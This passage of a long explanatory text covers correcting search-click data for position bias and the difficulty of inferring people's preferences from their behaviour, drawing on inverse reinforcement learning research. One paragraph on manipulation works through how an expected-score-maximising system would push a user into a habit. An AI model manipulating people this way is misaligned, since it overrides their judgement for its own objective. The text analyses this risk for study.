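An engine can partly tell good abandonment from failure by checking whether the person soon searches again for the same thing. It could also run an experiment, showing a direct answer to a random half of searchers. If the answer works, the people who see it should click less but not reword their queries more often. The experiment would still miss a convincing wrong answer, because someone who reads the wrong cartridge size leaves without clicking and discovers the mistake only when the cartridge doesn't fit.

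## Correcting clicks for what the searcher saw

Searchers rarely look at every result. When the woman in Leeds searched for "kitchen tap dripping", she clicked the third link and then the fifth. She may have read the first two and rejected them. She may never have scrolled as far as the ninth, in which case the lack of a click there is no evidence against it. An engine that ranks pages by raw clicks will therefore tend to keep the pages already at the top there, whether or not they are the best. To correct for this, its engineers have to estimate which results people looked at.

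### What people look at and what they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues had Cornell undergraduates answer ten questions using Google while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. Five questions required finding a particular page and five required finding a fact, and the students typed their own queries. The first phase had 34 students, 29 of whom had usable recordings. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

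That could simply mean that Google had put the best result first. So in the second phase the researchers secretly reordered the results for some students. They recruited 22 more students and got usable recordings from 16. Six of these saw Google's order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Five other people judged how promising each result looked.

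When students clicked only one of the top two results on unaltered pages, they chose the first in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges preferred it, but the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where the judges preferred that one. On swapped pages, they chose the second result in 7 of the 17 cases where it was better. The counts are small and come from about a dozen people, but they all point towards a bias for the top position.

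Rank didn't fully determine what the students clicked, though. Reversing the order of the results moved the average clicked position from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had kept clicking the same results, it would have moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten, so the actual shift was roughly a quarter of that. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported the same bias from an experiment with the same three orderings. Students given worse rankings examined them more closely but still succeeded less often. The 2005 paper's five authors all worked on this one too, so it adds little independent confirmation. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, also found that people took longer and failed more often when the page they needed was low on the list.

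A Dublin study, *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008), provides better independent evidence. In it, 30 science students answered 16 computing questions using an imitation of Google that sometimes listed results in reverse order. Google's top result drew 70% of first clicks in its usual place and 10% at the bottom. Moving the tenth result to the top raised its share from 2% to 41%.

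Researchers disagree about the cause. Joachims and colleagues attributed it to trust in Google, while Keane and colleagues thought people might stop at the first result that looks good enough. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) notes that studies linking rank to clicks had not directly tested the role of trust. The two explanations require different corrections, because someone who stops early never sees the lower results, while someone who trusts the ranking may see them and still skip them.

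The bias may also differ between groups of searchers. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the three-way experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks when shown first, 55% when shown second and 50% when shown at the bottom of a reversed page. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Most of them were studying library and information management or a related subject, which may have made them careful searchers. They also rated the results themselves right after each task, so some may have rated a result highly because they had just chosen it.

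In the same month, Wikimedia Research swapped the second and third results in 137,416 real search sessions and left them in their usual order in 157,713 others. The second position got more clicks than the third in both groups, but the result moved up to second place got fewer clicks than the usual second result. A flaw in how the software assigned users to groups makes the size of these differences unreliable, but the differences fit the laboratory finding that position and quality both matter.

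### Reading clicks as comparisons

Joachims and colleagues proposed a cautious way to use clicks. If someone clicks a result after skipping one above it, the engine counts that as a preference for the lower result. In the Leeds case, it would infer that the searcher preferred the third link to the first and second, and the fifth to the first, second and fourth. It would infer nothing about the links below the fifth.

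In the first phase, these inferred preferences matched a judge's preference between the summaries on the results page 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, the researchers also collected judgements of the full pages. The inferred preferences matched those 78.2% of the time, and two judges agreed 86.4% of the time. A click is slightly better evidence about the summary than about the page, because someone choosing a link has only seen its summary.

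Using only the last click raised the first-phase figure to 83.1%. This fits the case of the woman in Leeds, who left the third link after eight seconds. The rule that a result clicked later is always better than one clicked earlier matched the judges' view of the summaries only 46.9% of the time, no better than chance, and their view of the pages 64.3% of the time.

Skipped results are also flawed as training data because they only ever produce preferences against the existing order, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. A person who clicks the top result and leaves contributes no preferences, so a system trained only on these preferences tends to reverse the ranking.

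### Two models of clicking

The alternative is to model how people come to click. The *position-based model* assumes that someone clicks a result if she looks at it and finds it relevant:

P(click on result *d* at rank *k*) = *p*ₖ × *r*_d

Here *p*ₖ is the *examination probability*, the chance that a user looks at the result in position *k*, and *r*_d is the result's relevance, the chance that a user who looks at it will click. Relevance in this sense is narrower than what a person would want on reflection.

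In the *cascade model*, the searcher reads down from the top, clicks the first result she finds relevant, and stops:

P(click at rank *k*) = *r*ₖ × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₖ₋₁)

The chance that the searcher reaches a result now depends on the results above it. If the first result has relevance 0.5 and the second 0.4, the second gets clicks from 20% of searchers. If the first is replaced with a poor result of relevance 0.1, the second gets clicks from 36%. Under the position-based model, its click rate wouldn't change.

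Eye-tracking partly supports both models. The Cornell students mostly read from top to bottom, but 57% of those who clicked the first result had already looked at the second, which a strict cascade rules out. The cascade model also allows only one click, and the woman in Leeds made two. The position-based model gives the fifth result the same chance of being seen whether the first four are excellent or useless, but students who got reversed pages looked at more results.

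### Weighting each click by the chance of seeing the result

Suppose result A is at rank 1, where everyone looks (*p* = 1.0), and gets 300 clicks in 1,000 views. Result B is at rank 5, where a quarter of people look (*p* = 0.25), and gets 100 clicks in the same 1,000 views. A has three times as many clicks, but only about 250 people saw B, and 100 of them clicked, so B's relevance is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for A.

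*Inverse propensity weighting* does this calculation one click at a time. The propensity, *p*, is the chance that the searcher's opinion of a result could show up in the log. In the position-based model, this is the examination probability. Each click counts as 1/*p* clicks, so a click on A counts once and a click on B counts four times.

To see why this is unbiased, take one searcher and one result. Let *r* be 1 if she would find it relevant and 0 if not, and let *e* be 1 if she looks at it and 0 if not. In the simplest version she clicks only when both are 1, so her click is *c* = *e* × *r*. Her opinion *r* is fixed, and chance affects only whether she looks. The expected value of the weighted click is then

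E[*c* / *p*] = E[*e*] × *r* / *p* = *p* × *r* / *p* = *r*

Each weighted click is either 0 or 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the searcher saw the result. Its average over the cases where she sees the result and those where she doesn't equals her true opinion, which is 1 if she finds the result relevant and 0 if she doesn't. Averaging over many searchers gives the share who find it relevant. This fails if *p* is zero, because no weight can recover opinions about a result that nobody could see.

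Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel use the same step to score a ranking that no one has been shown. They measure a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower total is better:

true score = Σ rank(*d*) × *r*_d, over all results

estimated score = Σ rank(*d*) / *p*_d, over clicked results only

The rank is the result's place in the new ranking, and *p*_d is the examination probability at the place where the searcher saw it. On average, each relevant result contributes *p*_d × rank / *p*_d, which is its rank, and each irrelevant result contributes nothing, so the two scores are equal on average. Results without clicks drop out of the estimate, so engineers don't have to guess whether a searcher rejected them or missed them.

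For the two results above, keeping A first and B fifth gives a score of (300 × 1 + 100 × 4 × 5) / 1,000 = 2.3. Swapping them lowers the score to (100 × 4 × 1 + 300 × 5) / 1,000 = 1.9, which is better. Without the weights, the scores would be 0.8 and 1.6, so A would stay on top.

The method weights individual clicks and trains a ranker on features that different queries share, such as how well a page's words match the query. Unlike a table of average clicks, it doesn't require many people to type the same query, so it is useful for rare queries and for searches of someone's own files.

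The answer depends heavily on the examination probability. If 40% of people look at rank 5, B's relevance is only 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and A should stay first. B should move ahead of A only if fewer than a third of people look at rank 5. Chance also affects the estimate, because each click on B counts four times when the examination probability is 0.25. Even if that probability is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for B's relevance after 1,000 views runs from about 0.33 to 0.47.

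Large weights make estimates unstable, so engineers usually set a minimum value for *p*, which is called *clipping*. A minimum of 0.5 would lower B's estimate to 0.20 and rank A first again. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, clipping improved rankings when data was scarce. They also found that overestimating small examination probabilities did little harm, while underestimating them could do a lot.

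In the same simulations, a ranker trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved with more data, while one trained on corrected clicks approached the performance of a ranker trained on complete human ratings. But the simulated users clicked according to the model that the method assumes, so this was a favourable test. The researchers then trained on 21 days of clicks from a live search engine for scientific articles. They merged results from two rankers on one page and recorded which ranker's results got more clicks. The corrected ranker won 87 comparisons with the engine's hand-built ranker, lost 48 and tied 83. It won 95 comparisons with the uncorrected ranker, lost 60 and tied 102. These results are evidence that correction helps, although success was also measured by clicks.

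### Estimating how many people looked

Engineers can't put an eye-tracker in front of every searcher, so they estimate examination from the logs. The most reliable way is to move results at random. On the article search engine, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel spent seven days swapping the top result with one at a randomly chosen rank from 1 to 21. A result's relevance doesn't change when it moves, so it cancels out of the ratio of click rates:

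(*p*ₖ × *r*) / (*p*₁ × *r*) = *p*ₖ / *p*₁

If A's click rate falls from 30% at rank 1 to 7.5% at rank 5, the examination probability at rank 5 is 0.25 times that at rank 1. If it falls only to 12%, the ratio is 0.40, and the choice between A and B reverses. The ratios are enough, because multiplying every *p* by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. The drawback is that some people get a worse page during the test.

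Engineers can avoid this drawback if they already run several rankers at once. When one ranker puts a page second and another puts it fifth for the same query, the difference in clicks shows the effect of position. Agarwal and colleagues developed this approach in "Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions" (2019). It works only if the choice of ranker doesn't depend on what people search for. It also can't compare two positions unless different rankers have put the same page in them for the same query.

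A third approach estimates examination and relevance together by searching for the values that best predict the logged clicks. It needs no experiment, but the clicks may not be enough to determine those values. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example in which an engine shows four results, W, X, Y and Z, in two orders.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
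| First order | W: 90% | X: 64% | Y: 40% | Z: 5% |
| Second order | X: 80% | W: 72% | Z: 20% | Y: 10% |

The percentages are click rates, and everyone looks at rank 1. W and X both appear there, so their relevance must be 0.9 and 0.8. But Y and Z only swap places with each other. Y could have relevance 0.4 and Z 0.2, if everyone looks at rank 3 and 25% of people look at rank 4. Y could also have relevance 1.0 and Z 0.5, if 40% look at rank 3 and 10% at rank 4, and the click rates would be the same. Y might be the best of the four results or less than half as relevant as W, and we could not tell which from any number of further clicks on these two pages. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine its value, and Y's relevance is not identifiable here. Showing Y or Z in one of the top two places would make it identifiable.

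Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke reached a similar conclusion about widely used neural versions of joint estimation in "Unidentified and Confounded?" (2025). These models can separate the effect of position from relevance only if the same results appear in different positions or if results in different positions have similar features. A ranker that always shows results in the same order therefore produces poor data for training the next one, even if its rankings are good.

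### What correction cannot recover

Inverse propensity weighting assumes that position affects only whether people look. If they also trust the top result, some will click it regardless of relevance. Oosterhuis describes an extended model that allows for this:

P(click) = αₖ × *r* + βₖ

Here βₖ is the click rate that a completely irrelevant result would get at rank *k*. To correct for it, engineers subtract βₖ from the click rate and divide by αₖ. If β is 0.1 and α is 0.9 at rank 1, A's relevance falls from 0.30 to (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.9, or about 0.22.

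Oosterhuis then studied which click behavior this family of methods can correct in principle. Nearly all of the methods adjust each click or non-click for how the engine displayed the result, then average the adjusted values. He proved that such an estimate can be unbiased in general only if, for a given display, the click rate is a straight-line function of relevance. The position-based and cascade models both meet this condition.

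A searcher who compares all the results and picks one may not choose results in proportion to their relevance. Suppose her chance of choosing a result is its relevance divided by the total relevance on the page. If the other results add up to 0.5, doubling a result's relevance from 0.5 to 1.0 raises its share of her choices only from half to two thirds. Any correction of the usual kind will be biased for her, however much data the engine has. Real searchers probably do compare results to some extent. The Cornell students clicked less relevant results when the page as a whole was worse, which suggests that they judged each result partly against the others.

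Models that estimate everything jointly aren't subject to this proof, but Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that they give the right answer either. He also notes that researchers who prove their methods unbiased often apply clipping in their experiments, which makes the methods biased. He recommends calling the field "debiased" or "click-based" learning to rank instead of "unbiased". The usual measures of success also score each result separately, so they don't account for result diversification.

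Most tests of these methods used simulated clicks until the Chinese search company Baidu released real ones. The dataset, described in Zou and colleagues' "A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank" (2022), has about 1.2 billion search sessions and expert ratings of results for 7,008 queries. In "Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality" (2024), Hager and colleagues used it to repeat and extend earlier experiments. Standard corrections reliably improved predictions of what people would click, but they did not consistently improve rankings when measured against the expert ratings. The choice of training objective and input features greatly affected the results.

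This is a serious problem for the claim that correction recovers relevance, but it's less clear that the corrected rankings were worse for Baidu's users. Experts have to guess what a stranger meant by a short query, and outside labellers did this badly in the study by Verberne and colleagues. So a ranker could move closer to what searchers wanted while moving further from the experts' ratings. We can't tell from the Baidu data whether this happened, because no one asked the searchers what they wanted.

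### Clicks in Google's ranking

Despite these problems, Google relies on clicks in its Navboost system, and it sees many queries that its competitors never do. In its 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, the district court cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct query phrases. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

Evidence from the case suggests that Google's engineers also interpret clicks rather than just counting them. In a 2020 internal document, the engineer Eric Lehman described starting with a small set of results of known quality and learning what people do with good and bad ones. Google could then use those patterns to interpret behaviour on other results. In an interview that the Justice Department put in evidence in 2025, another engineer, HJ Kim, described a click signal based on how long someone stayed on a page before returning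 to the results. By that measure, an eight-second visit to the third link would count for little.

A ranker that learns from clicks on its own results can also lock in early mistakes. Keane and colleagues warned that a page that reaches the top will attract more clicks because of its position, and that those clicks will help keep it there. Competitors that receive Google's data under the court's remedy would inherit part of this problem. They would need the position of every result to correct the clicks, and they would learn almost nothing about good pages that Google never showed, because the probability that a searcher examined them is zero.

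### Clicks when an AI answer comes first

AI summaries at the top of the results page remove many of the clicks that these methods depend on. Pew Research Center measured this in "Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results" (2025), using the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

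The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two words, and people may click less after long, specific questions even without a summary. Google also disputed the study, saying its queries were not representative.

The drop in clicks may affect a ranker less than the change in who still clicks. Suppose one page explains how to replace a tap cartridge so clearly that the summary repeats all its steps, while another page is vague and the summary leaves it out. Searchers who would have clicked the clear page now read its steps in the summary and leave. The vague page loses fewer clicks, so an engine that still uses the old examination probabilities would lower its estimate of the clear page's relevance.

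Assigning the same lower examination probability to every result under a summary wouldn't fix this, because the loss depends on what the summary contains. Engineers could measure the loss by withholding the summary from a random share of searchers. They would have to measure it separately for different kinds of query, since a summary might tell the woman in Leeds which cartridge fits her tap but not save her a click to a plumber's website.

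## Why behaviour alone does not determine preferences

Even if the video app's engineers could predict exactly what the woman in Leeds would do on any evening, in any mood, with any set of suggestions on her screen, they still wouldn't know what she wants. The same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and mistakes, and watching her for longer wouldn't tell them which combination is hers.

### Working backwards from behaviour

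In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. They assumed the observed policy was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so.

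Far too many reward functions can explain the same observed behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that the chosen reward function is the right one.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what anyone prefers. More observation can remove some of the rest. If a commuter always takes the bus, she may like buses or just want the cheapest ride, and raising the fare above the price of a taxi would help show which. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching someone pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different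 environments, or with two different *discount factors* (the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay).

To infer a person's preferences from her behaviour, an observer must already know how she turns what she wants into choices. Ng and Russell assumed that she chooses perfectly, and Cao and colleagues assumed that her choices contain a particular kind of noise.

### The same choices under different assumptions

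The usual way to allow for mistakes is the *noisy-rational rule*, under which the chance of a choice rises with the exponential of its value:

P(option *i*) = e^(β × *V*ᵢ) / Σ e^(β × *V*ⱼ)

Here *V*ᵢ is the value of option *i*, and the sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high β she almost always takes the best option. With only two options, the rule becomes

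ln(P(clips) / P(articles)) = β × (*V*_clips − *V*_articles)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing clips. Developers who fit a reward model to raters' comparisons typically use this rule with β = 1.

Suppose an app offers a woman short clips or long articles each night, and she picks clips 80% of the time. Her odds of picking clips are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are 1.39. The preferences that the app's engineers infer from these choices depend on their assumptions.

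| Assumption | Calculation | Inferred values |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.39 / 1 | Clips are worth 1.39 more |
| β = 0.5 | 1.39 / 0.5 | Clips are worth 2.77 more |
| β = 1, and impulse adds 2 to the log-odds of clips | 1.39 − 2 = −0.61 | Articles are worth 0.61 more |

Every row predicts that she will pick clips 80% of the time, so another thousand nights of data wouldn't favour one over another.

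Halving β doubles every inferred difference in value, which is harmless if the same β applies to all her choices. The value of β matters if she is more careless at some times than at others. If she picks a film over a podcast only 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41), but does so when she is exhausted and her β is 0.2, the film is worth about 2.03 more to her than the podcast. This is a stronger preference than the 1.39 for clips, even though she acts on it less often.

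If she picks clips on impulse, she may prefer articles even though she often chooses clips. This is a realistic worry, and some researchers model media users as having an impulsive system and a deliberate one. The engineers might look for the impulse by comparing nights with mornings. If she picks clips only 35% of the time at breakfast, her log-odds of choosing clips then are about −0.6, as they would be if the impulse were gone by morning. But the same figures fit a woman with no such impulse who likes clips at night and articles in the morning. To decide between these explanations, the engineers have to assume either that her tastes stay the same through the day or that her self-control does.

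### Planners and rewards

This example is a case of a general result in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. If *R* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π her policy, then *p*(*R*) = π. A planner and reward function are *compatible* with π if together they produce it. The observer in their model knows all of π from the start.

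Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π, so that *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Acting cautiously doesn't solve this problem for an assistant either. A policy's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. They see the theorem as an instance of Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

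A planner that ignores rewards is a silly theory of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out silly theories like this one. They describe some *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward function, which fit any policy perfectly but are useless as guides to what someone wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the woman in Leeds |
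|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and watching clips is just what she does |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted every minute of it |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hated every minute and always picks what she hates |

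They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for the policy. Each pair in the table can be written as the policy plus a few extra lines of code, so its shortest program is close to this minimum length.

Simplicity also does little to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. Applying −*p* to −*R* produces the same behaviour as applying *p* to *R*, and the two programs differ by a couple of minus signs. In the sensible account, the woman values rest, usually goes to bed on time and gave in to impulse on Tuesday. In another account of nearly the same length, she dislikes rest, usually acts against her own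 wishes and on Tuesday slipped into doing something she liked.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for any "reasonable" programming language, a qualification they need because someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. But they only conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. This matters because in the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. If the minus signs add ten bits, the reversed account would be about a thousand times less likely than the sensible one, so favouring simplicity would nearly rule it out. If the sensible account needs thousands more bits than the degenerate ones, its prior probability would be negligible compared with theirs.

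Their arguments for the conjecture are fairly persuasive. A full account of someone's irrationality has to give the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible account therefore has to include judgements that aren't in the policy.

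Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that programs for the degenerate pairs can also run quickly, so counting running time doesn't rule them out. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude every pair in the table, but it would still allow a mixture in which the woman is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

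### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one hand that Bob could hold would beat it. Bob has been betting as if he has that hand, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These motives give her exactly opposite reward functions in this hand. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would settle the question for most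 observers, but only because they would assume that she plays to get what she wants.

If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could inspect its variables to check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables represent what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

The same difficulty affects manipulation. If an advert pressures someone into buying a product, the purchase could mean that she now wants it or that the advert overrode her judgement. A system that gives the first reading even a small probability may have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose it scores leaving her alone at 10, and pushing her into an easily satisfied habit at 200 if she really comes to want the habit and 5 if she doesn't. Even if the chance that she comes to want it is only 5%, pushing her has an expected score of 0.05 × 200 + 0.95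 × 5, or about 14.8, so a system that maximises the expected score would push her.

### Why better prediction is not enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". In his "easy" problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open.

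Christiano argues that if an assistant only has to match an expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But people want help from AI systems partly because the systems might make better decisions than they do. If an assistant used a perfect model of the woman in Leeds to choose how she spends her evenings, she would watch clips until one in the morning. To do better, the assistant needs a model of her mistakes that shows which behaviour to keep and which to drop. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Engineers can't train it in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because the impulsive interpretation and the breakfast-and-bedtime interpretation predict her behaviour equally well.

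He also doubts that a principled theory of the brain would solve the problem. Evolution most likely optimised the brain for something like reproduction, which is not the goal most people want an assistant to serve.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. A driver going from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a simple model of her errors is good enough. He doesn't expect this to work for designing a city or running a company. Choosing what to watch for an evening probably falls in between, since the options are few but the effects carry over into the next day.

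### How wrong the error model can be

If engineers have to assume an error model, they need to know how inaccurate it can be and still work. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming unlimited data. A system that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of a correct result if the person departs from it at all. One that assumes the noisy-rational rule will still identify the best course of action when her mistakes don't follow that rule, as long as she picks the best option more often than any other in every situation and picks every option at least sometimes.

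The system may still get the rest of the ranking wrong. Suppose the woman chooses bed on 50% of nights, clips on 30% and articles on 20%, although she values articles above clips. The system would correctly put bed first but rank clips above articles. On a train, where bed isn't an option, it would offer her clips. The whole ranking is guaranteed to be right only if her behaviour follows the noisy-rational rule exactly, though the engineers can be wrong about β. In the earlier example, where impulse makes clips her most frequent choice although articles are worth more to her, the system would get even the top option wrong.

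A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had supposed that it did, but their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proved otherwise. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5, where the rankings are nearly unrelated. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5.

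Suppose a user can go straight to bed or watch clips first, and watching clips first is worth 5 more to her. An altered reward function adds 900 for starting the clips and subtracts 1,000 for going to bed afterwards, one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the changes cancel out, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. The original and altered reward functions then predict the same behaviour, so an engineer who assumes 0.90 can't tell them apart from her behaviour. But if her real discount factor is 0.91, the changes add up to 900 − 910 = −10, and under the altered function watching clips first is worth 5 less than going straight to bed.

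A mistake about the effects of a person's actions can be just as damaging. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to move right might go straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so behaviour on this grid can't show which reward function the agent has. On a dry grid the agent always goes straight, so moving right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

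Small errors in estimating behaviour can also matter. Someone who picks clips 50.1% of the time and someone who picks them 49.9% of the time act almost identically, but under the noisy-rational rule they have opposite preferences. Neither would lose much by getting the option they like less, though Skalse and Abate prove that excluding such faint preferences doesn't restore the guarantee.

These are all worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. It would be strange to think anyone wanted an evening with 900 extra units of pleasure followed by 1,000 of misery, but engineers could rule this out only by assuming something about what people want. There is also evidence that imperfect models are worth improving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that when Chan and colleagues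 tested inference with many models of human bias, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

### Modelling particular biases

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to put known biases into the planner. In work that includes *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), they used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and biases together. The biases included short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that.

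A simple version divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose the clips are worth 6 and being rested the next morning is worth 10. On Tuesday night the clips count for 6 and being rested counts for 10 / 2 = 5, so the woman watches. On Sunday the clips are two days off and count for 6 / 3 = 2, while being rested is three days off and counts for 10 / 4 = 2.5, so she plans to sleep. The same values explain both the plan and the lapse. A constant discount factor couldn't explain both, because it would rank the two options the same way on both days.

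Evans and his co-authors reject the premise of Theorem 1 that the observer knows nothing about the planner, though they don't dispute the theorem itself. They consider only a short list of human biases, and this involves normative assumptions. They assume that the 10 and the 6 are what she really wants and that the steep discount is a mistake, but someone else could say that by Tuesday night she simply wanted the clips more. The list can also be incomplete, and the system would misclassify any bias it omits as a preference.

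*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can identify a person's exact preferences even when the person decides suboptimally. It studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the only preference to infer is how bad one type of mistake is compared with the other. A doctor who treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of an illness is acting as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. If all her patients had a chance near 0 or 100%, many different thresholds would fit her decisions, so uncertain cases make her preference easier to find. The paper seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, but it drops their premise that any reward function is possible and assumes from the start that the doctor dislikes both mistakes. That assumption is reasonable in a clinic, but it gives an engineer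 little help in inferring how someone wants to spend their evenings.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of writing it down. One method uses tasks in which the engineers already know what people want. For example, if they pay volunteers to find the shortest route through a maze, they can learn from the routes what mistakes people make, then apply the learned planner where the goal is unknown. Another method starts with a noisy-rational planner and adjusts it until it fits the behaviour, in the hope that the result stays near a sensible answer.

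Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version of this work a promising first try. It rejects their premise that the observer has only the behaviour. If the engineers know people's goals in some tasks, they have both the reward function and the policy for those tasks and can estimate the planner from them. But they have to assume that the volunteers want the money, and that people make the same mistakes in a maze as they do on a sofa at one in the morning. If the engineers start from near-rationality, they assume that people mostly act in their own favour, which steers the estimate away from the anti-greedy planner. Most people would accept these mild assumptions, but the method was still hard to use. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that it had significant practical problems.

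### Borrowing assumptions from language models

A newer suggestion is that language models have already learned the assumptions people use to interpret one another's behaviour. People write constantly about wants and mistakes, in novels, advice columns and posts about staying up too late. A model trained on this writing would probably treat the woman's behaviour on Tuesday as a lapse and give little weight to the possibility that she hates everything she does. If so, engineers could get the normative assumptions that the theorem requires from the model.

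This reply rejects the premise that an observer has to build the assumptions by hand, starting from choices alone. It doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is behaviour too, and Christiano's lookup table could include everything the woman would ever say. "I wish I'd gone to bed" is consistent with a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. Taking the sentence as sincere is a normative assumption, though a very safe one in ordinary life. The reply is therefore strong against anyone who thinks the theorem makes practical inference hopeless.

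It is weaker where people disagree. A model trained on everyone's writing has learned conflicting views about whether a late night is a failure of will or a well-earned rest, and its developers' choice of examples and raters for post-training influences which view it applies. People also overlook some of their own biases, and the model may have learned to overlook them too. Testing it on more human judgements would show how well it predicts what people would say about the woman's evening, but if people tend to misread evenings like hers, a model that makes the same mistakes would get a perfect score.

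## Inferring wants from conversations and personal histories

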